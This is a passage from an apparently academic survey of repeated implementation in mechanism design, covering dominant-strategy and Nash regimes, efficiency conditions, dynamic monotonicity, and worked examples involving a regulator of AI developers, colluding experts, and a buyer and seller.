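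Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns mechanisms that always deliver the target, and this regime delivers something else for T rounds. The agents also cannot reward or punish one another for their reports, because all the reports have been made by the time anyone could react. Lee and Sabourian observe that an overseer in this setting has only one piece of information to extract, and that the agents do not really interact repeatedly.

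### What the agents' choices cannot reveal

Some targets depend on how much an agent values each outcome, as well as how it ranks them. An agent that values outcome a at 10 and outcome c at 0 would rank outcome b between them whether it valued b at 8 or at 2. The overseer can find out which by adding to its list a choice between b for certain and a coin toss between a and c. The toss is worth 5 to the agent, so it prefers b if it values b at 8 and the toss if it values b at 2. If it lies, it gets 3 less whenever the overseer puts the choice into effect.

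If an agent would make the same choices in two states, no regime can distinguish those states by offering the agent more choices. Lee and Sabourian's example of the object that goes to one of three agents worked only because the state changed between rounds. If the object's value to agent 1 were fixed, agent 1 would rank every possible sequence of outcomes the same way whether that value was 30 or 10. The same would be true of agent 2, so both states would produce the same game.

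The claim that "every outcome function" is implementable must therefore cover only functions of the preferences that the agents' choices can reveal. Azacis (2017), in *Repeated Implementation with Overlapping Generations of Agents*, explicitly makes a similar assumption, that whenever an agent's type changes, the agent reverses its ranking of some pair of outcomes.

The regulator therefore still needs at least one developer whose preferences change with the risk. Without one, it learns nothing from the developers' choices about how risky their models are, no matter how many rounds it runs.

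### Why the overseer must be more patient

The length of the first phase depends heavily on the agents' discount factor. The table uses the same numbers as above (p = 1/9, ε = 1, B = 10) and an overseer discount factor of 0.999.

| Agents' discount factor | Length of the first phase | Share of the overseer's concern that falls after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7 rounds | 99% |
| 0.9 | 43 rounds | 96% |
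| 0.99 | 449 rounds | 64% |
| 0.999 | 4,509 rounds | 1% |

For δ close to 1, the first phase lasts about 4.5/(1−δ) rounds. This is finite for any given agents, but it grows without bound as agents become more patient, so no single waiting time works for all of them.

The last row of the table shows what happens if the overseer is only as patient as the agents. The condition for honesty requires the second phase to carry less than 1/91 of the agents' total discounted weight, so it also carries less than 1/91 of the overseer's. This is true at any discount factor, so making everyone more patient does not help.

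An overseer could achieve about as much in a single round by applying its target rule with a probability just below 1/91 and otherwise letting a random agent choose from a random pair. Repetition helps because the overseer and the agents can weigh the same rounds differently. Agents with a discount factor of 0.9 value everything after round 43 about as much as a 1 per cent chance today, while an overseer that only cares about the long run gives those later rounds all the weight.

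More frequent rounds do not shorten the wait either, if the agents discount by calendar time. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the first phase lasts 43 yearly rounds. With monthly rounds it lasts 514, which is still almost 43 years. The other parameters matter much less because they enter through a logarithm. If ε were 0.1 instead of 1, so that some lies reduced an agent's payoff by only a tenth as much, the first phase at δ = 0.9 would grow from 43 to 65 rounds. With ten agents and ten outcomes, the chance of drawing the right agent and the right pair falls to 1/450, and the first phase takes 80 rounds.

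The overseer also has a commitment problem. If the agents are honest, it has all the information it needs before round 1, so the first phase serves only to deter lying. In each of that phase's 43 rounds, the overseer would rather skip ahead and apply its target rule. If the agents expect it to do so, developer 1 can gain 9 per round by lying, and its report is no longer reliable.

### When early mistakes cannot be undone

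An overseer that cares only about the long run can tolerate any number of bad early rounds if they do no lasting damage. In the Borda example, honest reports in the first phase lead to the audit in five of every nine rounds, on average, and to the self-test in the other four. Over 43 rounds, that is about 19 self-tests the overseer did not want.

Suppose each of these self-tests carries a 1 per cent risk of an accident with permanent consequences. The chance of at least one accident in the first phase is then about 17 per cent. If the agents have a discount factor of 0.99, the first phase takes 449 rounds and the chance rises to about 86 per cent. This would still satisfy the theorem, since the overseer eventually applies the right rule, but the accident the overseer wanted to prevent may already have happened by then.

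The overseer can do much better if it has a safe option, such as a hold on all releases. Suppose it orders a hold in 99 out of 100 rounds of the first phase, chosen at random, and draws an agent and a pair only in the rest. The hold does not depend on anyone's report, so it changes the comparison between honesty and lying only by reducing the expected loss from each lie to a hundredth of its previous size per round. The length of the first phase depends on the logarithm of this loss, so at δ = 0.9 it only about doubles, from 43 to 87 rounds. The expected number of unwanted self-tests falls from 19 to 0.4, and the risk of an accident falls from 17 to about 0.4 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first phase takes 906 rounds, and the risk is about 4 per cent instead of 86.

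The overseer can therefore replace most of the early errors with delays. This is attractive if a hold does little harm, but a regulator that halts nearly every release for 87 rounds gives up a lot for information it already has. The approach also depends on agents taking small probabilities seriously. A 1 in 900 chance per round of losing a payoff of 1 now has to keep Developer 1 truthful, even though a lie would later bring it 9 in every round.

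### Settling for equilibrium

Much of this loss comes from requiring dominant strategies. *Virtual Repeated Implementation* (Chambers, 2003) gives a counterpart for Nash equilibrium, again with fixed preferences, in continuous time and with agents who know one another's preferences. In this setting, an overseer can implement any rule that gives every possible outcome some share of the time, however small. An overseer that wants only oil can therefore have oil almost all the time, with brief spells of the other fuels.

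Maskin's energy example shows how those brief spells help. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear in state 2. The states differ only in that Alice prefers coal to nuclear in state 1 and nuclear to coal in state 2. No single-round mechanism can achieve this, because oil does not fall in anyone's ranking between state 1 and state 2. Suppose instead that the authority's plan for state 1 is to use oil nearly all of the time, and gas, coal and nuclear for a short spell each. If the true state is 2 and everyone claims it is 1, Alice can ask the authority to replace part of the coal spell with nuclear. She would not want this in state 1, so the authority can safely agree. The original plan is therefore better for Alice than the altered one in state 1 but worse in state 2, so the authority can choose a different plan in state 2 without violating monotonicity.

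The brief spells can also help satisfy the no-veto-power condition. If the authority considers only plans that use every fuel for some time, nobody has a favourite plan, because everyone would always prefer a little more time on their favourite fuel. No plan can then be at the top of nearly everyone's ranking, so the condition holds. With at least three agents, Maskin's theorem implies that the rule can be implemented in Nash equilibrium.

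The unwanted spells can be very short with Chambers's overseer, while the dominant-strategy regime above had to give up nearly all of the agents' discounted future. Under dominant strategies, honesty has to be best against *every* combination of reports by the others, including those where one agent's lie changes the outcome in all later rounds, so the early losses have to outweigh the gain from that change. In the Nash equilibrium that Chambers's overseer relies on, the agents all announce the same state, and a single dissenter can change the plan only by asking for something it would not want if the others were telling the truth. Even a tiny gain is enough to make an agent dissent from a shared lie. But the agents have to know one another's preferences and predict one another's reports, which they do not need to do when honesty is dominant.

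Azacis shows that under a similar assumption the overseer need not give up any rounds in equilibrium. In this model, each agent lives for a fixed number of rounds and keeps the same preferences. Every so often, a new agent replaces the oldest. The agents know one another's preferences and everything that has happened, and each agent's payoffs add up over its lifetime without discounting. If there are at least three agents and they live long enough, the overseer can secure almost any target in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, from the first round onwards.

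The idea comes from one-round mechanisms with several stages. Suppose the agents announce state θ when the true state is φ. One agent may challenge the announcement. The overseer then asks an agent whose preferences differ between the two states to choose between a plan it prefers in θ and one it prefers in φ. If that agent chooses the plan it prefers in φ, the challenge is confirmed and the challenger gets its favourite plan. If not, the challenger gets something it likes less than the target for θ. The challenger therefore has reason to challenge lies but not the truth, and in equilibrium the agents report truthfully, so no one challenges.

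When rounds are sequential, each round's outcome takes effect while the test is still running. Azacis points out that these outcomes "cannot be undone", which limits what the overseer can still offer the challenger. This limitation matters less the longer the agents live, because the few rounds of testing become a negligible part of their lifetime. A long lifetime addresses the agents' incentives, but it does not repair lasting damage to anyone else if an agent makes a mistaken challenge and the test leads to a dangerous outcome.

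The method fails for two kinds of target. If all the agents can get their best possible lifetime payoff by lying, the overseer can't offer any of them a reward that would persuade them to challenge the lie. If the target for the reported preferences gives every agent the worst possible lifetime payoff, the overseer has no harsher punishment to deter a false challenge. In either case, the overseer can only implement a rule that always selects the same outcome.

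### When preferences do not stay fixed

All of these results depend on a state that lasts. In the regulator's case, a new generation of models may bring a new level of risk and new preferences among the developers. Suppose that preferences last for exactly 100 rounds and that the regulator asks for a new report each time they change. Honesty now has to survive a smaller temptation, since a lie can pay off only until round 100:

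(1−δ^T) pε > (δ^T − δ^100) B.

With the same numbers as before and δ = 0.9, the first phase still takes 43 rounds, which leaves 57 for the target. At δ = 0.99, it takes 99 rounds and leaves only one. A more patient overseer cannot improve on this, because the target phase ends when the preferences change and a new first phase must begin.

If the state changes in every round, there is no later phase, because a report from round 1 gives no information about the right outcome in round 44. The overseer could ask for new reports in every round and mix the target rule with random choices, but to keep honesty dominant it could apply the target rule only about once in 91 rounds, however long the game lasted. Even this would fail if the agents could reward or punish one another for past reports, as the two experts did.

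*From Equals to Despots*, a preliminary draft by Carrasco and Fuchs, studies the best possible scheme for a group that repeatedly has to take a joint action. In every round, each member receives new private information about which action it would like most. The members cannot pay one another, so the scheme has to motivate honesty through later decisions. Carrasco and Fuchs prove that this eventually leads to dictatorship, where the group always adopts one member's favourite action. If the members are extremely patient, the group can still come arbitrarily close to the payoffs it would get if everyone's wishes were known, but it cannot reach them.

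## Which outcomes can be secured in every equilibrium when agents are patient?

If the state changes in every round, an overseer that insists on dominant strategies can achieve almost nothing. Lee and Sabourian (2011) study an overseer that settles for Nash equilibrium but still wants every equilibrium to produce its target. In their model, a new state is drawn each round from the same distribution, and all the agents see it but the overseer does not. They show that, with minor qualifications, the overseer can secure a target if and only if the target is efficient. Efficiency here depends only on the agents' payoffs, so it doesn't count what the overseer or the public gains.

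In their example with the outcomes a, b and c, the agents could defeat Maskin's repeated mechanism by always claiming θ″. Their average payoffs per round, with equally likely states, show why efficiency matters:

| Plan | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target (a in θ′, b in θ″) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Always b | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Always a | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Reverse (b in θ′, a in θ″) | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

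Agents 2 and 3 gain from the lie, which can be sustained when δ is at least 2/3. Agent 1 loses 2 per round on average, but it would not gain by requesting any alternative that Maskin's mechanism offers it. An overseer that offered agent 1 a better alternative could stop this lie. That would not help against a lie that benefits all the agents, because none of them would want to abandon it.

### Joint lies that no regime can prevent

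A target is *efficient in the range* if no other way of matching its outcomes to states makes some agent better off on average without making another worse off. This must also hold for mixtures of such matchings, since agents can alternate between them from round to round. The target in the table meets this condition because it gives the agents the highest total, 8, and any change that helped one agent without hurting another would raise that total. The comparison covers only the target's own outcomes because those are the ones agents can obtain by pretending to be in another state. An overseer that always wants the same outcome can impose it, even if the agents would much prefer another.

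Lee and Sabourian prove that if some such alternative gives every agent strictly more than the target, no regime can secure the target once the agents are patient enough. Suppose a regime did secure it. Starting from one of its equilibria, the agents could agree to behave in state θ as they would have behaved in some other state, chosen so that the overseer enacts the outcome they prefer. The overseer sees only their messages, so it cannot tell the difference. If anyone departs from the plan, they all return to the original equilibrium and continue as if the pretended states had been real.

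The regime may reward an agent for breaking the lie, but the reward cannot be too large, or agents would also claim it when nobody was lying. Let ρ be the largest difference that the choice of outcome can make to any agent in one round. In the original equilibrium, dissenting costs an agent at most ρ in the current round, so the regime can add at most (1−δ)ρ to its later payoffs without tempting it to dissent there. During the joint lie, dissent may also bring the agent up to ρ in the current round. Its total advantage is therefore at most 2(1−δ)ρ. If the lie gives every agent at least g more than the target in each later round, on average, staying in line is worth δg more from the next round on. The lie holds if δg is at least 2(1−δ)ρ, which rearranges to

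δ ≥ 2ρ/(2ρ + g).

The two experts on tasks A and B each gain g = 1 by claiming the opposite of the truth. If the overseer can use only the four allocations in their mechanism, payoffs range from −1 to 2, so ρ = 3 and the threshold is 6/7. Lee and Sabourian's own formula replaces g with a number smaller than half the gain, because it also covers plans in which the agents alternate between several matchings. For the experts, it gives a threshold just above 12/13, but 6/7 is enough because they don't need to alternate.

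Even 6/7 is higher than necessary. An allocation that gives an expert 2 during the joint lie would have given it −1 if the reports had been true, whereas honesty would have given it 0. The regime can therefore add at most 1−δ to the expert's later payoffs, and breaking the lie brings the expert only 1 extra in the current round. The joint lie therefore survives every regime that uses these four allocations when δ is at least 2/3. An overseer can reach the same figure by making the rules depend on past reports.

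Higher stakes make collusion harder to sustain. If the overseer could also fine each expert up to 10, ρ would rise to 13 and the general threshold to 26/27. But as long as the overseer's power has some limit, sufficiently patient agents can still collude. Lee and Sabourian add that this remains true if the overseer sometimes learns the true state after a round, provided the probability is small enough.

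### A regime with an exit for every agent

If the target is efficient, any joint lie that changes the agents' payoffs leaves at least one of them worse off. Lee and Sabourian's regime gives that agent a way to avoid this loss. It works for three or more agents, each of whom reports a state and a non-negative integer in every round.

The reported states determine the current outcome. If all agents, or all but one, report the same state θ, the overseer enacts f(θ). Otherwise it enacts an outcome from the target's range that it fixed in advance. The numbers affect only what happens from the next round on:

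- If everyone names zero, the overseer uses the same mechanism again.
- If exactly one agent names a positive number, the overseer switches permanently to an exit schedule that gives this agent exactly its average payoff under the target.
- If two or more agents name positive numbers, the one with the highest number chooses the outcome in every later round. A tie goes to the agent listed first.

An exit schedule consists of rounds in which the agent chooses the outcome and rounds in which the overseer imposes a fixed outcome that the agent likes less. In the example, agent 1 would always choose a, which gives it 3.5 on average, while b gives it 0. Its target payoff is 2, so the rounds in which it chooses must have 4/7 of the total weight. At δ = 1/2, the rounds have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Letting agent 1 choose in rounds 1, 4, 7 and every third round after that gives 1/2 + 1/16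 + 1/128 + … = 4/7. These rounds match the positions of the 1s in the binary expansion of 4/7, and the same method works for any share between 0 and 1.

Sorin showed that such schedules also exist for more patient agents. Let s be the share of the remaining weight that the agent still needs. If the agent chooses in the current round, it needs a share of (s − (1−δ))/δ afterwards, which is possible when s ≥ 1−δ. If the overseer imposes the fixed outcome instead, the agent needs a share of s/δ afterwards, which is possible when s ≤ δ. If δ is at least 1/2, every s meets at least one of these conditions, so the overseer can always continue the schedule. If δ is below 1/2, s = 1/2 meets neither. Lee and Sabourian state their theorem for δ above 1/2. If the overseer can pay money, it may not need to alternate, since at any discount factor it can offer a fixed outcome and a payment that together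 are worth exactly the target.

Because of the exits, no agent in equilibrium expects less than its target payoff from round 2 onwards. Suppose everyone is about to name zero, and an agent expects less than its target payoff from the next round on. The agent can report the same state as planned but name 1 instead. This leaves the current outcome unchanged and gives the agent its target payoff from the next round on, so it would gain by deviating.

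Nobody names a positive number in equilibrium either. If someone did, an exit schedule or one agent's permanent control of the outcome would begin in the next round. Some other agent would then get less than it could by controlling the outcome itself, so it would gain by naming a higher number in the current round.

Since everyone keeps naming zero, the overseer only enacts outcomes from the target's range. Each agent gets at least its target payoff, and because the target is efficient in its range, no agent can get more unless another gets less. Every agent therefore gets exactly its target payoff. If no other way of assigning the target's outcomes to states gives the same payoffs, the overseer must also enact the target's outcome in each state. Lee and Sabourian call such a target *strictly* efficient in the range.

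An honest equilibrium also exists. If the others report the true state and name zero, one agent cannot change the outcome by misreporting the state, and naming a positive number does not change its payoff.

In the three-agent example, agent 1 can now name 1 to escape the plan of claiming θ″ forever, and its average rises from 0 to 2. The others cannot punish it afterwards because they have no more choices to make.

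The regime also secures targets that no mechanism can secure in one round. In another example from Lee and Sabourian, four voters choose among three options, and the entries are the points each voter gives to each option:

| Option | State θ′ | State θ″ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 3, 2, 1, 3 (wanted) | 3, 2, 1, 3 |
| b | 1, 3, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 3, 2 (wanted) |
| c | 2, 1, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 1 |

The overseer wants the Borda winner, which is option a (9 points) in θ′ and option b (10 points) in θ″. No voter ranks a lower in θ″ than in θ′, yet a no longer wins, so the target is not monotonic. But if the points are also the voters' payoffs, the Borda winner maximises their total payoff and is therefore efficient, so the repeated regime can secure it from round 2 onwards.

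### What else the overseer needs

To build the exits, the overseer needs an outcome for each agent that would be worth no more to that agent than the target if imposed forever. Lee and Sabourian call this condition ω. Where it fails, letting another agent choose may work instead. At least two agents must also disagree about the best outcome in some state, or no agent would have a reason to name a higher number. If all agents always agree on the best outcome, an overseer with an efficient target can let one of them choose. A small extra condition covers the case where an agent's fixed outcome is worth exactly as much to it as the target.

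To set the value of an exit exactly, the overseer must also know each agent's payoffs, the probabilities of the states and the discount factor. If the exit is too generous, the agent will leave even when everyone is honest, and if it is too poor, the agent will tolerate some collusion before leaving. The overseer must also commit to the regime, since it may later want to cancel the exit schedule.

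With only two agents, the overseer cannot tell who is lying when their reports conflict. For every pair of conflicting reports, it then needs an outcome that neither agent prefers to the target in the state the other reported. *Supplement to "Efficient Repeated Implementation"* (Lee and Sabourian, 2011) shows that when agents are patient, a single outcome that is on average worse than the target for both is also enough. The overseer imposes this outcome forever if the agents report different states and both name the number zero. For two developers, the outcome could be a permanent hold on releases. This deters lies, but one honest disagreement about the risk would end all releases.

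Even with three or more agents, the regime guarantees the target only from round 2 onwards. The exits prevent a bad outcome in one round by letting agents leave in the round before, so they cannot protect round 1. All the agents might claim the wrong state in round 1 and be honest from then on. No agent could stop this alone, because the overseer ignores a single dissenting report and the exit starts only in round 2. The unprotected round matters if a single wrong decision can do lasting harm, although it is far shorter than the 43 or more rounds that the dominant-strategy regime needed.

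If the target satisfies monotonicity and no veto power, the overseer can make the regime work from round 1 by using Maskin's mechanism in that round. It can also let the agents name numbers before they learn the first state, so that any agent that expects less than its target payoff can leave immediately. Lee and Sabourian prove that the regime also works from round 1 if agents choose the simpler of two equally profitable strategies. Lying in round 1 but being honest in the same state later is a more complicated strategy than always treating that state the same way.

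*Repeated Implementation: A Practical Characterization* (Azacis and Vida, 2019) later clarified which efficient targets an overseer can secure from the start. It proves that, with at least three agents who have strict preferences, an overseer that can use lotteries can implement an efficient target from round 1 if and only if the target passes a weaker version of Maskin's monotonicity test. The weaker test covers only lies that last one round, and it allows the overseer to offer a dissenter a different outcome now together with a different payoff later.

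Lower future payoffs can replace a payment today, as in the example of the object that agents 1 and 2 value at 30 and 10, or the other way round. Suppose agent 1 values it at 30, but everyone claims that agent 2 does. The overseer can offer agent 1 the object now in exchange for a later loss equivalent to 20 today. Agent 1 would refuse if it valued the object at 10, but at 30 it accepts, so it has a reason to expose the lie. With δ = 0.9, the overseer would have to lower agent 1's average payoff in later rounds by about 2.2, from 15 to 12.8.

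### Safety rules that all developers dislike

Efficiency is a natural goal for an overseer that wants to serve the agents, as in a vote or when dividing goods. A safety regulator wants to protect other people, often at the agents' expense. Suppose low and high risk are equally likely and the regulator wants a self-test at low risk and an audit at high risk. Each of three developers has these payoffs:

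| Safeguard | Low risk | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-test | 4 | 3 |
| Audit | 2 | 2 |

The target gives each developer an average of 3, while always claiming low risk gives it 3.5, so the target is not efficient in the range. If the regulator's harshest measure is a hold worth 0, then ρ = 4 and g = 0.5. In that case, developers with a discount factor of at least 16/17 can keep up the lie under any regime. The calculation excludes the public's benefit from audits because the public sends no reports and cannot break the lie.

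One way to make the lie unprofitable is to pay developers for audits. With a payment of 1.5, an audit is worth 3.5 to a developer, which is more than a self-test at high risk but less than a self-test at low risk. The target then gives each developer 3.75 on average, compared with 3.5 for claiming the same risk every time. The regulator could even let each developer choose between a self-test and a paid audit. The payment has to be between 1 and 2, because developers would always claim low risk if it were below 1 and high risk if it were above 2.

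This works because developers lose less by being audited instead of self-testing when risk is high than when it is low. The opposite seems at least as likely, since an audit of a dangerous model may find problems that delay its release. Suppose a self-test is worth 4 at either level, while an audit is worth 3 at low risk and only 1 at high risk. The payment would have to be at least 3 to prevent false claims of low risk but no more than 1 to prevent false claims of high risk, so no single payment does both. The same problem arises with the two experts, because whatever wages the overseer attaches to the two joint assignments, both experts would rather be on the worthless task when the states are equally likely.

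The regulator then needs payments that depend on something other than the reports. If self-tested high-risk models cause an accident one time in ten and low-risk models never do, a fine of more than 30 per accident lowers the value of self-testing a high-risk model from 4 to below 1. Developers then prefer the audit exactly when the regulator wants it. A fine of this size works only if the developer can pay it and it can make up for the accident.

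The other repair is to add a participant who knows the risk and loses from the lie, such as an independent evaluator. Suppose the evaluator earns 1 for each audit but suffers a loss of 5 to its reputation whenever a high-risk model escapes one. With the same developers, for whom audits are worse at high risk, the averages are:

| Plan | Each developer | Evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 2.5 | 0.5 |
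| Always self-test | 4 | −2.5 |
| Always audit | 2 | 1 |
| Reverse (audit at low risk, self-test at high risk) | 3.5 | −2 |

No other plan or mixture of plans is at least as good for everyone, so the target is now efficient in the range. If the developers always claim low risk, the evaluator can name a positive number and recover its average of 0.5. The regulator could not let the evaluator decide, because the evaluator would order an audit every time. An evaluator that cared only about audit fees would not be enough either, because it would be just as happy with the reverse plan, which the developers prefer.

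This assumes that the developers cannot bribe the evaluator. If the developers always claim low risk, they gain 1.5 each, or 4.5 together, while the evaluator loses only 3. If the agents can make side payments and enforce them by threatening to stop, the developers can pay the evaluator to stay quiet and still gain. The evaluator's loss from an unaudited high-risk model would have to be more than 8, instead of the current 5, to prevent this.

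The exits can be dangerous. A developer's exit must be worth 2.5 to it. If the regulator builds the exit from rounds in which the developer chooses and rounds with a hold, self-tests get 5/8 of the weight, however high the risk. In equilibrium nobody takes the exit, but an honest developer is indifferent between taking it and staying, so a small mistake or grudge could make it leave. Lee and Sabourian note that the overseer can make each exit worth slightly less than the target. Honesty is then strictly better, but the regime secures the target payoffs only approximately. A regulator with money could instead offer a permanent hold and a payment of 2.5 per round. The rule for several positive numbers would still give one agent permanent control.

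### Doing without the race to the highest number

Economists have long criticised mechanisms in which the highest number wins. Such mechanisms are unrealistic, and agents who want to win have no best choice because anyone can always name a higher number. One reply is that simpler rules may work in a particular case.

If the mechanism instead allows only a few numbers, agents may randomise among them in equilibrium. This is not a problem with unlimited numbers, because an agent can always name one so high that the others are very unlikely to exceed it. Matthew Jackson showed that in a one-round mechanism with finitely many messages, such a randomised equilibrium can even be better for all the agents than the target. Lee and Sabourian (2015), in *Complexity and Repeated Implementation*, show that an overseer of a repeated game can avoid this problem with simple, finite mechanisms.

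In their version for two agents, both report the state, the overseer enacts an outcome, and then each agent names 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the target is worth 10 to each agent, and one agent's exit is worth 10 to that agent and 4 to the other. The overseer can alternate between the exits to produce payoffs in between. The table shows what the agents can expect from the next round on, with agent 1's payoff first:

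| | Agent 2 names 0 | Agent 2 names 1 | Agent 2 names 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 names 0 | 10, 10 (continue) | 4, 10 | 4, 10 |
| Agent 1 names 1 | 10, 4 | 8, 6 | 6, 8 |
| Agent 1 names 2 | 10, 4 | 6, 8 | 8, 6 |

If only one agent names a positive number, the other does better by naming one too. If both do, agent 1 wants the numbers to match and agent 2 wants them to differ, so one of them always wants to switch. The only equilibrium without randomising is therefore for both to name zero. They can also each name 1 or 2 with equal probability, but this gives each an average of 7 instead of 10. An agent that expected this in a later round would leave before it happened, so it can occur only in round 1 on the path of play.

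Lee and Sabourian remove this possibility too, by changing the payoffs over time. Suppose that in round 2 the agents get 9 and 5, instead of 8 and 6, if both name 2. To keep each other indifferent, each must now name 1 with probability 3/5 instead of 1/2. An agent that randomises whenever it reaches this point therefore needs different probabilities in different rounds. It could get the same payoff by always naming 1, because 1 is as good as 2 if the other agent randomises, and if the other names 0, naming 1 leads to an exit worth 10, the same as the target. An agent that prefers the simpler of two equally good strategies would therefore always name 1. But the other agent would then stop randomising as well, so the original strategies would not be an equilibrium.

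Lee and Sabourian need agents to prefer a simpler strategy only when it does equally well after every possible history, including histories that never occur in equilibrium. With three or more agents, two choose from three numbers and the rest choose 0 or 1, so the mechanism does not become more complicated as the group grows.

But the finite version also requires each agent's exit to leave all the other agents below their own target payoffs. This condition is mild for two agents, but three developers with identical interests fail it, because an exit worth 2.5 to one of them is worth 2.5 to all three.

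## What changes when the horizon is short or the agents are impatient?

Lee and Sabourian's theorem applies to patient agents who interact forever. But a regulator's mandate may last only five years, and a developer may care about little beyond its next funding round. Mezzetti and Renou's condition, *dynamic monotonicity*, also covers these cases. It is necessary and almost sufficient for securing a target in every equilibrium, whatever the number of rounds or the discount factor. As in Lee and Sabourian's model, a new state is drawn from the same distribution each round, and all the agents see it.

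### One test for every horizon

A *deception* is a plan for the agents to lie jointly about the state. For each round, it specifies which state they will pretend to be in, given the true states of that round and earlier rounds.

A target is dynamically monotonic if the overseer can break every deception that would lead to a wrong outcome at some point. To break a deception, the overseer must be able to offer one agent, in one round, an outcome x now and an average payoff v in later rounds. The agent must have no reason to take the offer when everyone is honest, but must strictly prefer it to going along with the deception. The offer may come before the round in which the wrong outcome would occur.

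Suppose the true state is θ and the agents claim θ′. Write v_f for agent i's average payoff per round under the target, and v_π for its average payoff in later rounds if the deception continues. The offer has to satisfy

(1−β) u_i(x, θ′) + βv ≤ (1−β) u_i(f(θ′), θ′) + βv_f

and

(1−β) u_i(x, θ) + βv > (1−β) u_i(f(θ′), θ) + βv_π.

Under the first inequality, the agent turns the offer down if the claimed state is the true one and everyone will be honest later. Under the second, it takes the offer if the claim is a lie. The number β is the share of the remaining weight that falls on later rounds. If there is no last round, β equals δ. If round T is the last, then in round t

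β = (δ − δ^(T−t+1)) / (1 − δ^(T−t+1)).

With ten rounds and δ = 0.9, β falls from 0.85 in round 1 to 0.47 in round 9 and 0 in round 10.

In a single round β is 0, so the future terms disappear. The overseer then needs Maskin monotonicity, which requires an outcome x that some agent likes no better than f(θ′) in the claimed state but strictly prefers to f(θ′) in the true state.

When β is positive, the overseer can also adjust v. Combining the two inequalities shows that a suitable v exists, as long as the overseer is able to deliver it, exactly when

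β(v_π − v_f) < (1−β)D,

where D = [u_i(x, θ) − u_i(f(θ′), θ)] − [u_i(x, θ′) − u_i(f(θ′), θ′)]. D is how much more the switch from f(θ′) to x is worth to the agent in the true state than in the claimed state. The left-hand side is the future gain that the agent expects from the deception.

If there is no last round and δ is close to 1, the right-hand side is almost zero. The overseer then cannot break a deception that gives every agent more than the target in later rounds. Mezzetti and Renou prove that in this case a dynamically monotonic target must be weakly efficient in the range, meaning that no other way of matching its outcomes to states makes every agent strictly better off. If a deception leaves some agent with less than its target payoff, the overseer can keep today's outcome, f(θ′), and promise that agent its target payoff from the next round on, as Lee and Sabourian's exits do.

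The proof that the condition is necessary has agents behave as if the claimed states were real, as Lee and Sabourian's does. An agent that deviates can get only what it would turn down if the claimed state were true. If no such offer would tempt any agent to deviate in the true state, the deception is also an equilibrium.

With three or more agents, dynamic monotonicity and no veto power are together sufficient. Mezzetti and Renou extend Maskin's three-rule mechanism by letting each agent also name a future payoff. A lone dissenter gets the outcome and future payoff it asks for if it would have rejected them in the state the others announced. The overseer delivers the future payoff through a lottery in which the dissenter either chooses every later outcome or is punished. With only two agents, the overseer also needs an outcome that both like less than anything the target ever selects.

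A finite series of rounds is never harder for the overseer than a single round. Any target that passes Maskin's test is also dynamically monotonic over a finite horizon, and a target that is dynamically monotonic over a finite horizon remains so when another round is added. The argument works backwards from the last round, as it did for the two experts.

### A buyer and a seller who meet twice

Some targets can't be achieved in one round but can be in two. In Mezzetti and Renou's example, a seller has one good to sell in each of two rounds. Its quality is 10 or 14 with equal probability. The buyer and seller both see the quality. The overseer doesn't, but it wants them to trade at a price equal to the quality. The seller cares only about money, while the buyer is risk-averse. Suppose saving 4 is worth 3 to the buyer, overpaying by 4 is worth −5, and δ = 0.9.

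In a single round, the buyer and seller can claim that a good of quality 14 has quality 10, and the overseer cannot stop them. The seller would like a higher price, but it would like one just as much if the quality really were 10. The buyer is getting a bargain, so it would reject any alternative that it would reject in favour of a fair trade.

With two rounds, the overseer can have each agent report a quality or raise an objection in round 1. If the agents report the same quality, they trade at the price for that quality and report again in round 2. If they agree again, they trade at the price for the quality they reported, and otherwise they don't trade and nobody pays anything.

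Taken alone, round 2 still has a bad equilibrium. When the quality is 14, the buyer may report 10, and the seller must then accept a price of 10 or get nothing. A seller that expects this lie expects only 10 from round 2, whereas honest reports would bring it 12 on average. The overseer therefore lets the seller object in round 1. An objection leaves the first trade unchanged and sets the round 2 price at 11 whatever the quality. The seller will object if it expects the buyer to lie, because 11 is more than 10, but not if it expects honest reports, because 11 is less than 12.

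They might also lie only in round 1, claiming 10 for a good of quality 14. The buyer has to object to this lie despite profiting from it. The buyer can object by paying 14 in round 1 and receiving a bonus instead of a trade in round 2. Suppose the bonus is worth 4.5 to the buyer in round 2, or 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 in round 1.

- If the quality is 14, paying 14 costs the buyer nothing on balance. Its objection is worth 4.05, more than the 3 it gets from the bargain.
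- If the quality is 10, its objection is worth −5 + 4.05 = −0.95, less than the 0 it gets from an honest trade.

In general, a bonus y works if −u(−4) > δu(y) > u(4), where u is the buyer's utility from a surplus or a loss. Mezzetti and Renou note that such a bonus exists because the buyer is strictly risk-averse. A third party has to supply the money, and keeps the difference when the buyer pays 14 and the seller receives only 10.

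If the buyer and seller plan to lie in both rounds, the seller still gains by objecting. Further rules for conflicting reports remove equilibria in which someone maintains an objection, so in every equilibrium without randomisation the good sells at its true quality in both rounds. These rules prevent lying in the second round only because the seller can anticipate it in the first. If the seller learns in round 2 that the buyer intends to report 10, it can no longer object.

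### How impatient the agents must be

Even when the game has no last round, the overseer may be able to secure an inefficient target if the agents are impatient enough. For the two experts and their worthwhile task, Mezzetti and Renou put the bound at a discount factor of δ < 2/3.

The joint lie gives each expert 1 more per round than the target, so v_π − v_f = 1. Suppose B is the worthwhile task but both experts name A. The most useful offer lets one expert work on A alone. If B really is the worthwhile task, working on A costs nothing, alone or together. If A is the worthwhile task, working on it alone costs 2 more than working on it together. The switch is therefore worth 2 more in the true state than in the claimed one, so D = 2, and the condition is

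δ × 1 < (1−δ) × 2, which means δ < 2/3.

Higher wages do not raise this bound, because a wage is worth the same in both states and drops out of D.

At δ = 0.6, for example, the overseer can offer the expert a wage of 2 for working on A alone now and an average payoff of 0.5 per round from then on. If the experts are lying, the offer is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, more than the 1 they get from lying. If they are honest, it is worth 0.4 × (2 − 3) + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1, less than the 0 they get without it. Repeating the original mechanism unchanged would fail at this discount factor, because under that mechanism the experts can sustain their joint lie whenever δ is at least 1/2.

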